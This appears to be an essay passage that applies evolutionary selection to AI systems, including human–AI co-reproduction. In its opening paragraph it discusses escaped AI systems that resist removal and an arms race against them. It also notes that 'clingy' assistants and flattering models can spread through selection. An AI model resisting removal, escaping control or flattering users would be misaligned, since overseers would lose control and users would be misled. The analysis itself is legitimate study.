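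Imperfect attempts to remove escaped AI systems could favour the ones that are hardest to remove. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry compare this with the overuse of antibiotics, which favours resistant bacteria. Subtler clingy assistants spread for the same reason. Boudry accepts this but expects a long arms race rather than a final victory for the escaped systems. He says that computer viruses have not destroyed computing and that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. He acknowledges an exception in the several species of large animals that our ancestors drove to extinction, but he attributes this to humans being much more intelligent than those animals. He expects domesticated AI systems to help us hunt the feral ones. His optimism therefore depends on the domesticated systems remaining loyal and roughly as capable as the escaped ones.

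### Model, company or human–AI system

The number of copies of a model could grow enormously even if the model does little to cause the growth. A company that spends its revenue on data centres will run more copies of its models next year, even if those models have no drive to be copied. Its managers may want growth, or its investors may demand it. The tendency to expand would then belong mainly to the company, and the model would be like cattle, which are numerous because people breed them for food. Retraining the model to be less ambitious would not slow the expansion.

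A model's success can also conflict with its maker's, just as selection within groups can conflict with selection between them. If a flattering model wins users but eventually ruins its maker's reputation, flattery spreads among models while the companies that tolerate it fail. However, a model with public parameters could survive its maker's bankruptcy, because other companies could still run it.

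The computer scientist Joanna Bryson objects to describing any of this as evolution. In *Engineering and Responsibility* (2025), she argues that people who engineer a system are responsible for it in a way that nobody is for true evolution. This is a good reason not to say that a harmful product "evolved" when a company could have tested it and didn't. But it doesn't make the evolutionary description false, as unconscious selection shows. A company that understood how a trait spreads would also have less excuse for ignoring it.

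People and AI systems might also come to reproduce together. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) examines whether the two could become a single evolutionary individual, as happened when separate microbes merged to form complex cells. Biologists call such changes major transitions, and Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) counts only seven or eight in nearly four billion years.

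An earlier paper, *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, argues that the requirements for such a transition are modest. People and their AI devices must keep changing in response to each other in ways that affect fitness, and something must pass those interactions on to offspring. Parents could do this by copying the contents of their own devices onto their children's.

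Suppose that one assistant's advice led its users to have more children, and that parents gave each child a copy of it. Both the assistant and the families would become more common, and the tendency to expand would belong to the two together, since neither could have spread as far alone. But this would work only if children kept the assistant they inherited. At present people change products often, and companies update millions of copies at once, so a child's assistant would probably soon resemble a stranger's more than the one the parents used.

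Even a human–AI combination that reproduced as a unit would not necessarily have a mind of its own. In *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, Shi (2026) separately asks what further organization it would need to become a single thinking individual. Without that organization, the combination could spread for generations even if nobody involved wanted it to. The parents would want healthy children, and the assistant would give the advice it was trained to give.
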